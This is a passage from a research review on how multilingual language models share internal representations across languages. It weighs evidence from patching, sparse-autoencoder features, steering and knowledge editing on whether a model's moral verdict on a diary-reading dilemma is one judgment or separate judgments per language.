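Swapping states shows what a run can use, not what it normally does use, and this is the most important limit on using the method to decide whether a model has one judgment or three. Suppose a state from the English diary question makes a Hindi run answer "wrong". The Hindi run can then work with an English-derived state, but it may not normally build the same state itself. *Bridge Routing Heads* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution. It tested two large models in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish on questions that need an intermediate step, such as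 naming the capital of the tennis player Rod Laver's home country. Correct answers relied on a pool of heads common to all five languages, but also on further heads that hardly overlapped between languages. Part of that separation follows from the method, which set the common heads aside before looking for the others, but the models still did not use exactly the same heads to reach the same correct answer in two languages.

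### Does language or content come first?

Dumas and colleagues found that models determine the output language before the concept. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, reported what looks like the opposite order. They studied how models complete factual statements that combine a subject, such as France, with a relation, such as "capital of". They copied the internal state at the last token of English prompts into prompts in other languages, using two decoder-only models, XGLM and EuroLLM-9B, and one encoder-decoder model, mT5.

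In the first two models, copying a state transferred the relation at earlier layers than the output language or the answer. When the researchers copied a middle-layer state from "France's capital is" into a Spanish prompt about the official language of France, the model typically named the capital, in Spanish. At later layers, the state transferred both the relation and the language, so copying it into a Spanish prompt about the capital of Germany produced "Berlin" in its English spelling. At still later layers, the state contained the answer itself, and the model said "Paris" whatever the receiving prompt asked about.

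Much of the conflict between the two studies comes from what each counts as content. In one it is a relation, which is part of the task. In the translation experiment it is a concept, such as "book", that the answer will express. Fierro and colleagues suggest that the model first assembles an instruction at the last token and then applies it. In a translation prompt, the instruction is to translate into Italian, so it includes the language from the start. In both studies, the language reaches the last token before the answer does.

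The late target language in Qian and Scherrer's results needs a different explanation. In their tests, English and other widely used Latin-script languages switched early, at around layers 15 to 17, while the late group included Chinese, Hindi, Russian and closely related language pairs. Italian, the output language of the book prompt, would probably belong to the early group, although Qian and Scherrer did not test it. The two studies may therefore have measured different steps, one in which the model shifts toward a familiar Latin-script language and one in which it settles on a language that it has to distinguish from that default.

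Patching also has a limitation that affects any claim about order. If one piece of information always reaches the last token before another, no patch there can transfer the second without the first. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) met this problem with sums of weekdays and months. The number to add reached the last token at layer 15 and the starting day or month arrived later, so only a patch at the starting day's own position in the prompt could isolate it. For the same reason, "book" in Chinese appeared only when the patch moved to the word itself.

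The stage at which "limone" appears was less pronounced in Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 1.5 than in Llama-2, which suggests that language and concept arrive closer together in those models. In mT5, the relation and the language arrived at about the same time. Fierro and colleagues attribute this to mT5's design, in which a separate component processes the whole prompt first, so the part that writes the answer does not need to retrieve the two in stages.

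The final step that puts a concept into the output language seems to work wherever the concept came from. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) examined a model that answers questions about images. Copying the output of 16 attention heads from a run in another language made the model name the original object in that other language, in 95% of cases on one task and 88% on another. When the researchers injected a noun before these heads had acted, the model usually wrote it in the language of the question, but when they injected it afterwards, the model mostly wrote the English word. A step like this could express a single shared verdict in both Hindi and Chinese, but it would work just as well on verdicts that the model had formed separately for each language.

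## Features and circuits shared across languages

Activation patching cannot show whether an English run and a Hindi run normally take the same steps, so researchers break hidden states into features and trace how some features activate others. A circuit is a group of connected features that carries out a task. If the English, Hindi and Chinese versions of the diary question all went through one circuit, that would be good evidence that the model makes one judgment rather than a separate one in each language. Most existing studies cover grammar, antonyms, translation and arithmetic, which are simpler than moral questions.

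### From hidden states to circuits

The individual numbers in a model's internal states, often called neurons, are hard to interpret because one neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, mention a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the hidden state *h* as a sum of features instead:

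h = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ + ε

Each *v* is a feature, and each *f* is how strongly that feature is active in this state. The vector *b* is the same for every state, and ε is the part of the state that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training pushes the autoencoder to keep ε small and almost every *f* at zero. In the autoencoders that Qian and Scherrer used, only hundreds of features were active at a time, out of 10,000 to 100,000. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and label the feature accordingly, for example as "plural noun".

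An attribution graph shows the connections between features. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They first trained a stand-in with 30 million features to replace the model's multilayer perceptrons. For each prompt, they kept the real model's attention patterns fixed and added error terms for everything the stand-in missed. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, removed minor contributions and grouped features with similar meanings.

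For example, the model answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce the answer. Because the graph describes the stand-in, it is only a hypothesis about the real model. Lindsey and colleagues tested this hypothesis by suppressing the Texas features in Claude itself and activating California features instead. Claude then answered "Sacramento". They found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

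### Grammar in 23 languages

Brinkmann and colleagues looked for shared features in Llama-3-8B, which Meta trained mostly on English, and in the deliberately multilingual Aya-23-8B. They trained linear probes on each model's middle layer to detect grammatical properties, such as past tense or feminine gender, in 23 languages. For each property and language, they then selected the 32 features that most influenced the probe.

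For some properties, the sets of most influential features overlapped by up to 50% across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The overlap was about as large in Llama as in Aya, so it does not seem to require a balanced training mixture.

The team next removed every feature that mattered in at least two languages, which cut the average accuracy of Llama's probes to 61%, close to guessing. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features cut it to 64%, so the probes relied mostly on a small group of very multilingual features.

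Some features that strongly affected the probes had less effect on what the model wrote, so Brinkmann and colleagues also changed single features while the models translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often switched a sentence from present to past, or from masculine to feminine, and rarely disturbed other grammatical properties. Some properties were hard to change with a single feature, and the researchers often had to push features far beyond their normal range, which sometimes produced nonsense.

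The autoencoder's training text may also affect the result. Most sparse autoencoders are trained only on English, as Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) note in *Multilingual Steering by Design*. Brinkmann and colleagues trained theirs on mostly English text, though they checked that it could reconstruct other languages. An autoencoder that has seen little Hindi may have no features for distinctions found only in Hindi. Those distinctions would end up in the error term, and the languages would look more alike than they are.

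### The opposite of "small"

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The attribution graphs for the three prompts had much the same structure. Features for smallness and for antonyms, which respond in many languages, activated features for largeness. Separate features detected the language of the text, for instance from its opening quotation mark, and led the model to give the word for "large" in that language.

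The researchers then replaced each of the three parts in turn:

- **The operation.** They suppressed the antonym features and added synonym features taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used.
- **The word.** They replaced the smallness features with heat features, also from an English prompt, and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
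- **The language.** They replaced the early language-detecting features, and the model gave the same answer in the new language.

These swaps are more specific than patching word concepts, because they change one step of a computation and leave the others in place. However, the first swap changed the answer only when the synonym features were raised to about four times their normal strength, and the researchers used six times. The threshold was similar in all three languages, as one would expect if the model used the same mechanism for each.

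The circuits differed across the three languages. Of the 27 features in the multilingual parts of the graphs, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three graphs after pruning. The link from the antonym features to "large" also seems to work by changing attention patterns, which these graphs cannot represent.

Lindsey and colleagues tested how general this sharing is by comparing the features active in paragraphs on many topics with those active in their French and Chinese translations. For each pair of languages, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, while features in the first and last layers were highly specific to each language. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed more overlap than a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two Latin-alphabet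 languages, English and French. This fits the idea that larger models share more features across languages, but the comparison covers only two models.

In preliminary work published in *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) found that the overlap also rises as a passage goes on. The last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs shared more features than the first sentences did, while in unrelated paragraphs the last sentences shared fewer. They conclude that the model builds up a fuller understanding as it reads. A one-line question about a diary might therefore produce less overlap than a page-long dilemma.

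In Claude, the multilingual "large" features still often had stronger direct connections to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages. Output in those languages depended more on additional features for producing words in a specific language. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a multilingual representation with English as the default output. This may be another reason the logit lens shows so much English, because a feature that responds equally to every language would still appear as an English word if its strongest direct connection is to that word.

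### A shared space without English

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model places inputs with similar meanings close together, whether they are sentences in different languages, computer code, images or sounds. The name comes from a theory in neuroscience that a central "hub" in the brain combines information from regions specialised for sight, hearing and so on. In a model, the early layers would map each input into the hub, the middle layers would compute there, and the last layers would turn the result into words.

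Researchers compared hidden states for 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations. In the middle layers, sentences were more similar to their translations than to unrelated sentences. This held for two Llama models, for the mainly Chinese model Baichuan-2 and for BLOOM, which has no dominant language. When decoded with the logit lens, the middle layers tended to produce tokens in the main training language, English for Llama and Chinese for Baichuan, but BLOOM's showed no clear tendency toward one language. BLOOM therefore represented translations similarly even though it had no obvious pivot language.

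Wu and colleagues also tested whether the models use this space. They took the difference between Llama-3's hidden states for "good" and "bad" and added it to the model's hidden states while it continued Spanish and Chinese texts. The English pair changed the sentiment of the continuation about as well as the equivalent Spanish or Chinese words, without much loss of fluency. This experiment comes closer to a moral verdict than others in this area because "good" and "bad" are evaluative words. But it measured sentiment, which can be positive even when the text describes an act that the model would call wrong.

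Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained their own small models because off-the-shelf models differ in many ways besides their training languages. They used text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20% to 90% of it, depending on the model. One further model learned only from the other four languages, in equal parts. The researchers also trained the feature-finding tool on a balanced mixture of languages so that it would not favour the dominant one.

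They scored each feature by how evenly it responds to the languages. If *p* is one language's share of the text sequences in which the feature is active, the score is the entropy

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₅ log p₅)

divided by its maximum, log 5. A feature that is active equally often in all five languages scores 1, and one that responds only to Arabic scores 0. One that divides its activity equally between French and German scores about 0.43.

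In the 12-layer models, the scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again at the end, whatever the share of English. The model trained without English showed the same pattern, peaking in layers 5 and 6. Harrasse and colleagues conclude that the shared space is a property of the architecture rather than a result of English dominance. The evidence is still limited, because the models trained from scratch had at most 178 million parameters and those with four layers did not show the pattern. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model did show the pattern.

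English had some influence in these models. As its share of the training text grew, the overlap between English features and those specific to other languages rose from 77% to 84%. The output language depended partly on a small set of very active features in the last layers. When the researchers replaced one language's features there with another's, words in the new language became much more likely, though getting exactly the right word usually took further adjustments.

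The idea of a latent English pivot combines two claims, that languages share their middle-layer processing and that the shared representations resemble English. The results of Harrasse and colleagues support the first claim even for a model that had no English to pivot through. The second seems to depend on the training data and on how a model connects its shared features to words. In the diary question, the amount of English in the middle layers therefore does not reliably show whether the model judges once or three times, because a model with no trace of English there could still process all three versions through the same features.

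### Translation through a shared space

If models represent different languages in a common space, they might translate by mapping a sentence into that space and then expressing it in another language, without separate mechanisms for each pair of languages. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) tested three predictions of this idea, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B.

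The first prediction is that the quality of a translation depends on how well the model handles each language, and not on the particular combination. Brinton and colleagues approximated each score as

score ≈ μ + α(source) + β(target)

where μ is the overall average, α depends only on the source language and β only on the target language. This accounted for 93% of the variation between language pairs in Llama and 88% in Aya, which leaves little for anything peculiar to, say, Hindi and German.

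The second prediction concerns attention heads. The researchers measured which heads contributed most to correct translations in the 56 directions between eight languages, and some heads were among the top 20 in every direction. Disabling the ten most helpful heads for a target language lowered translation scores about twice as much as disabling random heads in the same layers. Disabling the helpful heads also made the models worse at multiple-choice questions that involved no translation, but had a smaller effect on a grammar test.

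Finally, a model should learn to translate a new language mostly by getting better at that language. Brinton and colleagues trained Llama further on ordinary text in Xhosa, a language of southern Africa, with no paired translations. Its score for translating Xhosa into English rose from 16.8 to 24.8, nearly matching the 24.9 achieved by training on paired sentences. A smaller Aya model got 73% of the benefit of paired training this way.

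These experiments examine whole heads and overall scores, so they do not identify the features that carry the meaning. One head could also function somewhat differently in different languages. Brinton and colleagues expect models to also have mechanisms specific to translation, and they do not claim that the shared space is the only route.

### Features that look shared but are not interchangeable

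A feature can be active in two languages without having the same effect in both. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) tested this with school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. They used five models of up to 4 billion parameters and kept only the problems that a model had solved in all six languages.

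They first counted how many of the 128 active features two languages had in common on the same problem. The models differed enormously:

| Model | Features shared between languages |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% |
| Qwen3 (two sizes) | from 11–15% in the earliest layers tested to 50–62% in the deepest |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% |

The low figure for Llama and the substantial overlap that Brinkmann and colleagues found in a larger Llama model may differ because the two studies measured different things. Brinkmann and colleagues compared the features that mattered most for one grammatical property, while Bogdanov and Huang compared everything active at a given distance from the end of two separately written solutions, which may have reached different steps at that point.

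Bogdanov and Huang then swapped the values of the shared features between languages, for example by using the values from the French run in the German run. If the features were interchangeable, this should change little. In one Gemma layer where languages shared 96.5% of their features, the swap changed the model's most likely next token at the end of its reasoning in 63% of cases. In another layer, where they shared 95%, it did so in 31%. Swapping more features causes more disruption, so the researchers also calculated the disruption per feature.

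They used that measure to evaluate a second autoencoder, GI-SAE, which they trained to give similar features for the same problem in every language. GI-SAE made the languages look more alike in almost every layer of every model. But disruption per feature fell in all 25 Qwen layers, in 7 of 17 Llama layers, in 7 of 20 Phi layers and in none of the 16 Gemma layers. Judged by similarity alone, nearly all of these layers would have counted as improvements.

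The shared features carried some information about the problem. In most checks, swapping their values between two languages on the same problem did less damage than using values from a different problem or scrambling them. But the most consistently shared features tended to mark the end of a sentence or the phrase that introduces an answer, rather than steps in the middle of the calculation. In the diary case, English and Hindi runs might likewise share features that signal an upcoming verdict without sharing the evaluation that decides it.

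Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, found a similar gap with features that are active when a model is about to translate. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 each had 22 features that recurred in all four language combinations used in the search. Only one per model consistently improved translation when strengthened and harmed it when removed. The other 21 in each had small or inconsistent effects. The Gemma 2 feature worked in all 23 language combinations tested, including some without English, and the Gemma 3 feature worked in nearly all. So language-neutral mechanisms exist, but a list of recurring features greatly overstates how many there are.

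### Other languages leave traces in English

Even fully shared features may not be neutral, because the languages in the training text can alter the concepts themselves. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models that differed only in their training text and random starting values. Some learned only English, and others English plus Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German.

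The researchers aligned the internal states of each pair of models using 3,000 common English words. They then measured where 1,000 other English concepts fell on 50 contrasts, such as red versus white or individual versus collective. For example, "wedding dress" might be closer to red in a model that has also learned another language than in an English-only model.

In all 32 comparisons, the bilingual models differed more from the English-only models than English-only models with different starting values differed from each other. The gap remained when both models were trained on the same amount of English, and when they were trained on different English documents. On average, it was largest in the middle layers, where the other studies find the shared space. The same concept could move toward either end of a contrast, depending on the second language.

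Mukherjee and colleagues measured only internal states, so it is unknown whether these shifts change what a model writes. They also trained only one model for each bilingual condition, and the models were small, with 310 million parameters. If larger models behave similarly, a concept such as "privacy" would carry associations from several languages even when the question is in English. A model could then apply the same evaluation to the diary in all three languages, one that is neither purely English nor neutral between them.

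## Four ways to reach the same verdict in every language

Shared features and successful patches show that two languages have some processing in common, but not that they have the evaluation in common. When a model answers "wrong" to the diary question in English, Hindi and Chinese, at least four processes could explain the match:

- (A) English-like judgment: the model turns each version into an English-like representation, evaluates that, and puts the verdict into the language of the question.
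- (B) Language-neutral judgment: the model turns each version into a representation that is no closer to English than to Hindi or Chinese, and evaluates that.
- (C) Parallel routes: the model evaluates each version with processing specific to its language, and the verdicts match because it learned similar attitudes from the texts in each language.
- (D) Answering habit: the model hardly evaluates the act. It tends to say "wrong", to be lenient or to pick the first option, whatever the language.

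For a question *x* in language ℓ, the differences are easier to see in symbols:

A and B: verdict = write_ℓ(judge(read_ℓ(*x*)))

C: verdict = write_ℓ(judge_ℓ(read_ℓ(*x*)))

D: verdict = write_ℓ(habit(format of *x*))

A and B both use a single "judge" step for every language and differ only in what the "read" step produces. Under C, each language has its own "judge" step. Under D, the content of the question barely affects the verdict. Real models may mix these processes, for example by judging familiar acts in a neutral space and falling back on a habit for unusual ones.

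### The analogy with bilingual people

In 1953, the linguist Uriel Weinreich made a similar distinction between three types of bilingual people, which *Bilingualism and Second-Language Learning*, a chapter from the US National Academies, summarises. In compound bilinguals, a word and its translation represent the same concept, as in B. Coordinate bilinguals have a separate set of concepts for each language, as in C. Subordinate bilinguals understand their weaker language through their stronger one, as in A. None of the three types corresponds to D.

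In *Don't Trust ChatGPT when your Question is not in English*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) applied these types to GPT-3.5 and concluded that it was largely subordinate, with English as its dominant language. They asked it in Chinese for a famous brand of baseball bat, but used 蝙蝠, the word for the flying animal. The model answered as if they had used the correct word. When they wrote "tiger" instead, it replied that the question made no sense. Of the two languages, only English uses one word for both kinds of bat, so the confusion suggests a route through English. The model was also less accurate on mathematics and common-sense questions outside English, but this is weaker evidence, because a model with language-neutral concepts could also do worse in languages it handles poorly.

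Basirat (2025), in *Multilingual Learning Strategies in Multilingual Large Language Models*, examined the hidden states of two smaller models, BLOOM and mGPT, and reached a different conclusion. The models looked mostly coordinate, with little sign of dependence on English.

Research on people suggests caution about such labels. According to the National Academies chapter, psychologists essentially gave up looking for behavioural differences between Weinreich's types because the distinction was so hard to turn into a test. *Shared vs separate structural representations* describes one difficulty. People tend to reuse a sentence structure they have just met, even in their other language, and either a shared grammar or two separate but linked grammars would explain this. Researchers therefore check whether the effect is weaker between languages than within one, as it should be if the grammars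 are separate.

### What each hypothesis predicts

The same comparison works for models. If a model has one "judge" step, training it to give a new verdict in Hindi should change its English verdict about as much as its verdict on a Hindi paraphrase. If it has parallel routes, its verdict on the paraphrase should change more than its English verdict.

| Hypothesis | Patching between languages | Training in one language only | Steering | Disagreements |
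|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. English-like judgment | English states work in every language | Training in English carries over to the others; training in another language carries over less | Vectors from English work best everywhere | Occur where translation into English loses or adds a meaning |
| B. Language-neutral judgment | States from any language work about equally well | Carries over from any language to all the others | Vectors from any language work about equally well | Come from misreading the question or wording the answer badly |
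| C. Parallel routes | States from another language work poorly, at least before the verdict forms | Stays mostly in the language of training | Vectors work best in their own language | Follow differences between the training texts in each language |
| D. Answering habit | A state from a different question works as well as one from the same question | Changes answers to unrelated questions too | One vector shifts all answers, whatever the act | Follow the wording and the order of options |

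These are predictions for pure cases, and some results fit more than one row. A patch could succeed even with parallel routes if all the routes end by encoding their verdicts in the same way. English vectors could work best under B if the model represents English text more precisely.

### The argument against three witnesses

The argument against counting three languages as three witnesses has four steps:

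1. The languages share the model's middle layers.
2. The model forms its verdict in those layers.
3. The answers in English, Hindi and Chinese therefore express the result of one computation.
4. Their agreement therefore adds little to the evidence that any one of them provides.

The first step is trivially true if it means only that the model processes every language with the same weights. The argument works only if the languages also use the same components and representations, which is a matter of degree.

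Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*, gave models the same items in ten languages and recorded which neurons were active at the last token. In their main model, BLOOMZ-7B, disabling the neurons that were active in all ten languages cut performance by up to 91.6%. But the model had far fewer of these neurons when it recalled facts than when it judged whether one sentence followed from another. Almost no neuron was consistently shared, or consistently specific to one language, across all the items in a task. A model could therefore process the diary question in much the same way in every language, but process another dilemma more differently from one language to the next.

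Basirat's results are also weak evidence against the first step. In BLOOM and mGPT, the language of a text became easier to identify from the hidden states in deeper layers, and information about word classes, such as nouns and verbs, was in a separate region for each language. But hidden states would also form separate regions if each were the sum of a shared concept and a language part, as the averaging experiments suggest. Basirat also tested word classes rather than meanings.

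### Where the verdict forms

The second step needs evidence about evaluation as well as words and facts. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) provide some in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They wrote pairs of English phrases that differ in a word or two, such as "comforting" and "mocking" a crying child. For each pair, they measured how much more a model favoured words like "good" over words like "wrong" for the better act. They tested 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

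The researchers then copied the last token's hidden state from one phrase to the other, layer by layer. The copied state first carried half of the model's preference about 53% of the way through the layers, or 67% when the prompt ended in "morally". This is close to the depth at which Qian and Scherrer could transfer reading-comprehension answers between languages, roughly 44 to 59% of the way through their three models. The overlap makes the second step plausible, but the copied state still lacked half of the preference at that depth.

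Liga and colleagues also found attention heads that help produce the preference between moral and immoral acts. Disabling ten of them in each model typically removed about a fifth of that preference. The heads mattered at least as much for judgments of prudence, manners, taste and evidence, so they seem to be part of a general mechanism for evaluation. When the models had to choose between "Option A" and "Option B", these heads clearly mattered in only about half of the models. A model might therefore form its verdict on the diary differently when the prompt lists two options.

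All of these prompts were in English, so the study does not show that a Hindi question uses the same heads. The third step of the argument depends on this being true.

### The same answer from separate stores

Even if the languages share much of the middle layers and the verdict forms there, each language could still draw on its own stored associations. Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) tested this for facts in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*. They had models complete about 35,000 facts in 13 languages from prompts such as "Bach was born in the city of".

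They measured consistency and sharing for each pair of languages. Consistency is the proportion of facts known in the first language that the model also knows in the second. To measure sharing, they changed the model's weights so that it gave a false answer in the first language, such as the wrong birthplace for Bach, and checked whether it gave the same false answer in the second. The false answer should appear in both languages if they use a single shared record of the fact, but not if each has its own copy.

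In every model compared, facts were consistent across languages more often than edits to those facts carried over. For BLOOM, average consistency between languages with different scripts was 36%, but only 8.4% of successful edits carried over. Both figures were higher for Mistral-7B between languages with the same script, at 54.7% and 37.6%. The two measures sometimes ranked language pairs in opposite orders. Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian agreed more with Latin-script languages than with one another, yet edits spread more easily among the three than to Latin-script languages. So a high rate of agreement between two languages does not show how much of the model's internal representation they share.

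Three editing methods, including ordinary training on a single example, gave similar results, but the models all had about 7 billion parameters and the edits targeted the middle layers. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, found that the problem persists in newer models. They used a recent method to edit one set of facts in Llama-3.1-8B in English. The new answer became more probable than the old one in 97% of cases in English and 90% in German, but in only 54 to 59% in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese.

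Their explanation starts from how these methods work. The methods treat part of a layer as a lookup table, in which the internal state for "Bach" is a key and the information about Bach is a value. If an edit changes the value for the English key by *r*, the simplest method changes the value for the Hindi key by

α · *r*

where α measures how closely the Hindi key matches the English one. For German, α peaked at about 0.4. For Hindi and Urdu, it stayed below 0.08 in every layer, so less than a tenth of the edit reached those languages.

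If an edit fails to carry over to another language, that may not mean the model stores the fact separately for each language. Verma and colleagues warn that the layer where a method writes an edit is not necessarily where the model stores the fact. A Hindi prompt, for example, might retrieve the fact from a shared store by a path that bypasses the edited layer. An edit that carries over is therefore stronger evidence of a shared store than a failed edit is of separate ones.

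The parallel with moral verdicts is also imperfect, because a model can store Bach's birthplace as a single association but may have no stored verdict on reading a friend's diary. It may instead work one out from broader associations with friendship, secrecy and consent, only some of which are shared between languages. For moral questions, the third step is therefore a hypothesis to test, since it doesn't follow from shared layers or matching answers.

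### One judgment, run three times

Under A and B, it is true both that the model makes one judgment and that the languages share a pipeline. The model runs separately for each conversation, as a calculator does when someone enters the same multiplication three times. If the calculator's multiplication key is faulty, all three results will be wrong in the same way. Likewise, the model's runs in different languages count as one judgment when used as evidence, because each applies the same "judge" step.

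Whether that step works on English-like or neutral representations makes little difference for this purpose. The choice between A and B only affects whether the shared errors are more likely to come from English speakers' assumptions or from a blend of many languages.

The fourth step therefore holds under A and B, though the "read" and "write" steps can still fail separately in each language. Matching verdicts are some evidence that the model understood the Hindi and Chinese versions and that its late layers did not alter the result, but they add little evidence about whether the evaluation itself is right.

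Under C, agreement can add more, provided that the training texts in the different languages do not contain the same mistakes.

### Agreement from habit

Under D, a single verdict carries little information about the diary, and agreement across languages adds none. Zhang and colleagues found a clear example when they asked GPT-3.5 whether sentences contained a pun, using sets in which half of the original sentences did. The model answered yes so often that its accuracy was close to 50% in every language. Yet when they asked where the pun was in the original English examples, it was right 96.5% of the time. A model can therefore process the content well and still give a yes-or-no answer that hardly depends on it.

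Other models show such habits too, and in other languages. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o, in English, German and Polish, and found that putting questions in a yes/no format significantly changed the answers in all three languages. In *Position of Uncertainty*, Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues (2025) studied a different habit, in which models neglect information at certain places in a prompt. Across five languages, including Hindi, this habit depended mainly on the model, with some variation by language.

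A habit can also make a model's answers differ between languages. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that one Qwen3 model performed almost equally well in English wherever the right option appeared, but its performance varied more in Arabic, Japanese and Spanish. GPT-5.2 also showed a stronger position bias outside English. DeepSeek-V4 showed almost none, even without written reasoning, so the habit is not inevitable.

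Steering can make a general tendency to approve look like a shared moral judgment. In all 14 models that Liga and colleagues tested, adding one direction to the hidden states made both acts in a pair look better, even when one was mocking someone and the other was comforting them. If a similar vector made verdicts more lenient in English, Hindi and Chinese, it might be acting on a shared evaluation or only on a shared tendency to approve. Researchers would also need to check that the verdicts in each language still distinguish reading a diary without permission from reading it with permission.

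## Why shared representations still give different answers

Even a model with a single "judge" step can answer differently in different languages, because it has to convert each question into the shared representation and then convert the result back into words. Researchers have traced such failures mainly with factual questions, which have the same right answer in every language. They have found that consistency can break down on the way into the shared space, in the middle layers and on the way out. They have tried repairs at each point, and a repair that works also gives evidence about the cause.

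### Names and meanings that do not reach the shared space

To answer a Japanese question about the capital of France, a model has to connect フランス with what it learned about France in other languages. In *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this connection in 12 models, using 2,619 facts in 17 languages. They asked each model to translate a fact's subject ("France") and object ("Paris") from one language to another, then asked for the fact itself in both languages. Their consistency score is the number of facts the model got right in both languages, divided by the number it got right in at least one.

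In every model, language pairs with better translation of subjects also had higher consistency, with a correlation above 0.7. For individual facts, Liu and colleagues counted the names as aligned if the model correctly translated either the subject or the object in at least one direction. Almost all facts passed this easy test. Gemma 3 12B passed it for over 99% of facts but gave the right answer in both languages for only 64%. Of the few facts that failed the test, no model got more than 10% right in both languages. Connecting the names therefore seems nearly necessary for consistency, but it is far from sufficient.

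The correlation could also arise because a model that is weak in a language does badly at everything in that language. The repair by Liu and colleagues helps separate these explanations. They added the English name in brackets after the original one, as in "フランス (France)", and left the rest of the question in Japanese.

| Model | Accuracy, before and after | Consistency, before and after |
|---|---|---|
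| Gemma 3 12B | 0.73 → 0.76 | 0.78 → 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 → 0.76 | 0.74 → 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.67 → 0.73 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.39 → 0.55 |

Only the name changed, so in these cases the model had stored the fact but failed to retrieve it because of the foreign spelling. The gain was largest in OLMo-2, which was trained mostly on English text. But most of the inconsistency remained in all four models, so names explain only part of it.

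Models that reason before answering also struggle to transfer knowledge between languages. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) found that a difference in script predicted failed transfer better than a difference in language or language family. Giving the models the key names in their source language helped most when the scripts differed.

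A model can also recognise every name and still misrepresent what a question says. Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can you map it to English?*, introduced a measure called DALI that checks one item at a time. In their example, the premise "I am a cat" can end in "Meow" or "Woof", and the French version in "Miaou" or "Ouaf". The item counts as aligned if, in a given layer, each English ending (with its premise) is closer to its own translation than to the other French ending:

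sim(Meow, Miaou) and sim(Woof, Ouaf) > sim(Meow, Ouaf) and sim(Woof, Miaou)

In 30 of 33 combinations of language, test and alignment measure, alignment was higher for items that Llama-3.1-8B got right in both English and another language than for items it got right only in English. The difference was statistically significant in only eight. An item with two endings can also pass an alignment check by luck. At one layer, 92.9% of Hindi story items passed, but only 64.9% passed a stricter version that also required translations to be closer to each other than the two endings within one language.

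Ravisankar and colleagues found stronger evidence with activation patching. They took 148 reading questions that the model had answered correctly in English but incorrectly in Italian. When they copied the English state at layer 14 into the Italian run, at the second-to-last token, 68.9% of the answers became correct. Some of these corrections could have happened because the copied state carried the letter of the right option, so they also copied states from unrelated English questions with the same correct letter. For 41.2% of the 148 questions, only the state from the matching question worked. The late layers of the Italian run could therefore produce the right answer once they had a suitable middle-layer state. It remains unclear from this experiment whether the original Italian state was poor because the model had misread the passage or because it had made a mistake in working out the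 answer.

### Drift in the middle layers

A model may also read a question adequately but then process it in a language-specific region of its hidden states. Lim, Aji and Cohn looked for this in three sizes each of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 (*Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, 2025). They used the logit lens at every fourth layer to compare the probabilities of the answer options in the question's language with those of their English translations.

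The smaller models favoured English in the middle layers, while the larger ones moved toward the language of the question. In Gemma 2 27B, the question's language overtook English from layer 22 onward. A plot of the hidden states for 50 translated questions showed a similar difference between model sizes. In Gemma 2 9B, the languages mostly overlapped between layers 18 and 38. In the 27B model, they overlapped only partly, between layers 14 and 26, and then separated into clusters.

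In small models, this drift was associated with worse transfer. On a reading test, the further Qwen 2.5 3B moved away from English in a given language, the fewer correct answers that language shared with the others (a correlation of −0.5). In the 32-billion-parameter version, the correlation was zero. But on a test of common sense, it stayed at about −0.9 in the larger model. Lim and colleagues conclude that larger models drift further from the shared space but still retrieve knowledge across languages better, perhaps because they have room to store it separately for each language.

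To test whether the drift causes errors, they steered the models back toward English. For each language *m*, they averaged the difference between the hidden states for 50 English questions and their translations, and added a multiple of it to the state at the last token:

h ← h + γ · mean(h_English − h_m)

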